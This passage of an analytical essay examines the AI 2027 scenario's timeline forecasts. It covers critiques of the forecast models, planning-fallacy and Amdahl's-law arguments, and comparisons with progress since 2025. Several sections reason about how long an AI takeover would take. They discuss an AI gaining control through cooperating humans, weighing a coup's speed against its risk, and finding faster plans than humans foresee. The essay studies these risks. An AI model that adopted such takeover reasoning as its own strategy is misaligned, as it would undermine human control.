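The most thorough criticism of these distributions is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist. Much of it concerns the shape of the curves, but part of it addresses uncertainty that the first version of the models left out.

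The forecast relies on METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task (in human working time) an AI system can complete. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a curve in which this length keeps doubling and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, infinitely many doublings take

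T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T/α

With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the task length becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. With α at 0.05 this takes 90 months, and at 0.15 it takes 30. The first version of the model drew T from a distribution but kept α fixed, which titotal calls crazy for one of the model's most influential numbers. It also fixed the starting task length, although METR had published error bars for it.

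titotal mostly analysed the medians of the inputs and conceded that this is only an approximation, because the median of a sum of lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians. For a critic who thinks the forecast is too early, that correction helps the argument. titotal's final judgement is that the wide ranges in the scenario still severely understate the uncertainty.

Lifland accepted several of the corrections, and he and Kokotajlo awarded titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland's updated model used a distribution for α. They disagreed that a model should leave out an influence for which there are no data, arguing that an estimate based on judgment is better. They also maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, which still had a probability of roughly 25 to 40 per cent in the updated models. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a bug of their own, which had overstated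 how much AI systems would speed up research along the way and had moved the median by about nine months.

The replies are a reasonable defence of attempting a forecast. But they don't justify the narrow reading that many people took from the story, and the authors' own tables never supported it.

### Choosing the most plausible next step

The AI Futures Project wrote its scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to the end. It then threw the draft away and repeated the process.

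One sympathetic reviewer, who expects events to move nearly as fast, argued that this method builds in the planning fallacy. At each point the most plausible next step is that nothing strange happens, but over several years something strange nearly always does, such as a trade war, a terrorist attack or a scandal involving an important executive. Some surprises speed things up, but they can't save as much time as a war or a strict law can add. The reviewer's most likely story had humans losing control at the end of 2027, while the median date was around 2030 or 2031.

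Suppose each of the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 has a 3 per cent chance of a disruption that causes a six-month delay. The most likely event in any one month is no disruption, so a story that follows the most likely event each month has none. But the chance of getting through all 33 months without a disruption is only 37 per cent, and the average delay is about six months. A writer could add a disruption, but any particular one would make the story less likely.

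Kokotajlo called this a reasonable criticism of any forecast made by something like planning. Lifland gave it less weight because his own median for artificial general intelligence had moved from around 2060 to about 2031 over the previous three years. A general rule that everything takes longer than expected would have made his old forecast worse.

AI progress was faster than Lifland expected, which is good evidence against applying the rule blindly to AI progress. His experience is weaker evidence about a plan with physical steps, for which overruns in construction and other large projects are more relevant.

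The list of steps can also be incomplete. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* writes that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI systems have crossed the ones on the list. A reply points out that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, but agrees that there is a lesson in the past belief that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. The table of gaps includes an "anything else" row for this reason. Lifland's median for it is 5.5 months, and FutureSearch's is 14.7.

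### Skills that must all be in place

The limit on the shopping trip described earlier is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share W of the work stays at human speed, the whole job can go at most 1/W times as fast. The speed-ups of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 in the takeoff forecast require W to be below 20, 4, 0.4 and 0.05 per cent respectively.

*When Decades Become Days*, a post on the AI blog Second Thoughts, lists what would have to hold for such speeds. AI systems would have to handle nearly all AI research activities, including those that need judgement, and become good at everything else without much practice outside the laboratory. The post contrasts this with Waymo, which has improved its self-driving cars over many years by watching them on real streets. When Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco, the idle cars honked at each other in the middle of the night, which nobody had foreseen.

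In a discussion with readers, the same writer imagined AI research as 200 activities, with AI systems superhuman at 190 of them. If the other ten make up 1 per cent of the work, progress can be at most a hundred times faster. One reader replied that the scenario's milestones already depend on the AI's weakest skill. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task in AI research, so none of those tasks stays at human speed.

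That reply answers the objection to the speed-ups, but it makes each milestone a merge point. The superhuman researcher exists only when the slowest skill is ready, so the estimate of the time before it has to include that wait. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe four situations for this gap:

- No further work is needed (15 per cent).
- The system needs new training environments (25 per cent).
- It needs training environments that take much more computing power (30 per cent).
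- Researchers have to solve a new scientific problem (30 per cent).

The forecast combines these situations as alternatives, exactly one of which is true. A real system might lack several skills at once, with a different obstacle for each. An obstacle in the last two situations would take human researchers between 2 and 15 years to overcome, with a median of about 5.5 if the duration is lognormal. If there were two independent obstacles of this kind, the median time to overcome both would be about 8.4 years. At the speed-ups in the forecast, this would lengthen the gap from about 6.5 months to 10.

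Even the best researcher has to wait for experiments to run, and the scenario allows for this. Its 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at 30 times human speed, make algorithmic progress only four times as fast. Reaching the later milestones depends on choosing experiments better, so that the wait shrinks much further. The gap from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher depends on the speed-up growing from 5 to 25 times, while the last gap depends on it growing from 250 to 2,000 times. If the wait can't shrink that far, the date for superintelligence is therefore the most doubtful.

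### A story that is not a prediction, and a different finishing line

The safety researcher Joshua Clymer has written a story of an AI takeover that takes two years, which he says is not a prediction. The story is meant to make such a takeover easier to imagine, so the two years shouldn't be read as a mode or a median. People do quote such figures as estimates, however, and the difference between a mode and a median can be large. The table shows what two years would imply if a plan's total duration were lognormal with a coefficient of variation of 1.

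| If two years is the | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Mode | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 10th percentile | 5.8 | 8.2 |

An author who wants to show how badly things could go will tend to pick a fast run, which belongs near the bottom of the table. Such a story can still help someone decide how quickly people would have to react in a bad case.

In 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed AI that can do without humans, which is a much stricter condition than AI that has taken control. In the AI Futures Project's story, humans lose control in December 2027, but in 2028 many people still go to the economic zones to build factories under the AI system's instructions. It takes until late 2029 for the robot economy to need them for little more than a few niche goods.

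Independence from humans is a large merge point. An AI system that wanted to survive without people would need electricity, raw materials, chips, robots and the means to repair all of them, and it would have to wait until none of these depended on people. A system could gain control much earlier by relying on people who cooperate, willingly or not, so the physical branches are on the critical path only if the plan has to end in independence. People whose estimates of a takeover's length differ by years should first check whether they mean the same endpoint.

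The time to independence also depends on how fast a robot economy grows. The scenario estimates that a robot economy without human trade would double in about a year at first. It also notes that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that some plants and insects double in weeks. Growing a thousandfold takes ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year and ten months at one a month. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the doubling time, which acts as a shared delay factor for all ten doublings.

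### The pace of events since 2025

The AI Futures Project compared its scenario with what happened. According to a later Second Thoughts post, the project first judged that AI progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and that AI systems were speeding up AI research by only 17 per cent of the predicted amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts overall progress at about 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace.

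If the whole story ran at 65 per cent of its speed, the 32 months from its publication to December 2027 would become about 49, and superintelligence would arrive in spring 2029. At 70 to 90 per cent, it would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. These calculations stretch every part of the story equally, but its later dates depend on AI systems speeding up AI research, the prediction that did worst in the first grading. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already moved further than a simple stretch would suggest, putting the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original models, largely because the group now expected less speed-up before that point.

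The 2026 update also added a step to the model for training an AI system with a better algorithm before that algorithm can help. Including this training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Waits like this are easy to leave out of a network. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would add to the forecast times.

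These comparisons test predictions about AI progress but can't test the takeover itself, because the AI system in the story does not start working against its company until September 2027. Even if every prediction up to that point came true, that would not show how long it takes to capture a government or build a robot industry.

The simulations also stop at superintelligence. For 2028 to 2030, the scenario gives dates and some discussion of growth rates, but no distributions of step durations and no calculation of the wait where branches meet. *AI 2027* therefore has a schedule risk analysis for only part of the path to superintelligence, and its published uncertainty ranges do not cover the takeover.

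### A faster plan that nobody has thought of

Most of the errors described so far make estimates too short. Estimates could also be too long, because a superhuman planner could find a faster route than any humans have written down. The scenario's authors compare their task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Second Thoughts similarly argues that a superintelligence would probably improve on any idea people now have for speeding up AI research.

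The argument has a simple mathematical core. The written plans are a subset of all possible plans, so

duration of the fastest possible plan ≤ duration of the fastest written plan

This always holds if the written plan would work and its duration is right. It doesn't show how much faster the unknown plan is, but the example plan shows how much faster it would have to be to cancel the other errors. At human speed, the example plan takes 448 days on average, and the point estimate is 300. For the average to fall to 300, the AI system would have to be certain of finding a plan that takes a third less time, or have a two-in-three chance of finding one that takes half as long. If the system thinks a hundred times as fast as a human, the average is 250 days and the point estimate is 102, so it would have to be certain of finding a plan that takes about two-fifths of the time.

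Neither is absurd, since replacing three branches that must all finish with three of which any one is enough would do it. The argument is strongest where the plan includes steps only because people saw no way around them, and weakest where the goal itself needs a lot of physical work, as it does for a system that has to do without humans.

The fastest plan may not be the best one for the AI system. In the race ending, the system could attempt a coup in December 2027, which would be faster, but it rejects that plan as too risky. If unknown plans involve a similar trade-off between speed and risk, a clever planner might use some of its extra options to raise its chance of success, even if the takeover then takes longer.

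The writer may also have missed obstacles, such as gaps that researchers discover only after crossing the first ones. The evidence on which error is larger comes from AI progress and is mixed. Lifland's median moved almost thirty years closer in three years, but events have so far moved more slowly than the scenario he helped to write.

Someone who believes in unknown shortcuts can add them to the estimate as a branch with its own probability and duration. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a plan that takes a quarter of the time, the 448-day average falls to about 347 days, still above the point estimate of 300. Leaving the estimate at 300 because of unknown shortcuts assumes that they happen to cancel the errors in the written plan.
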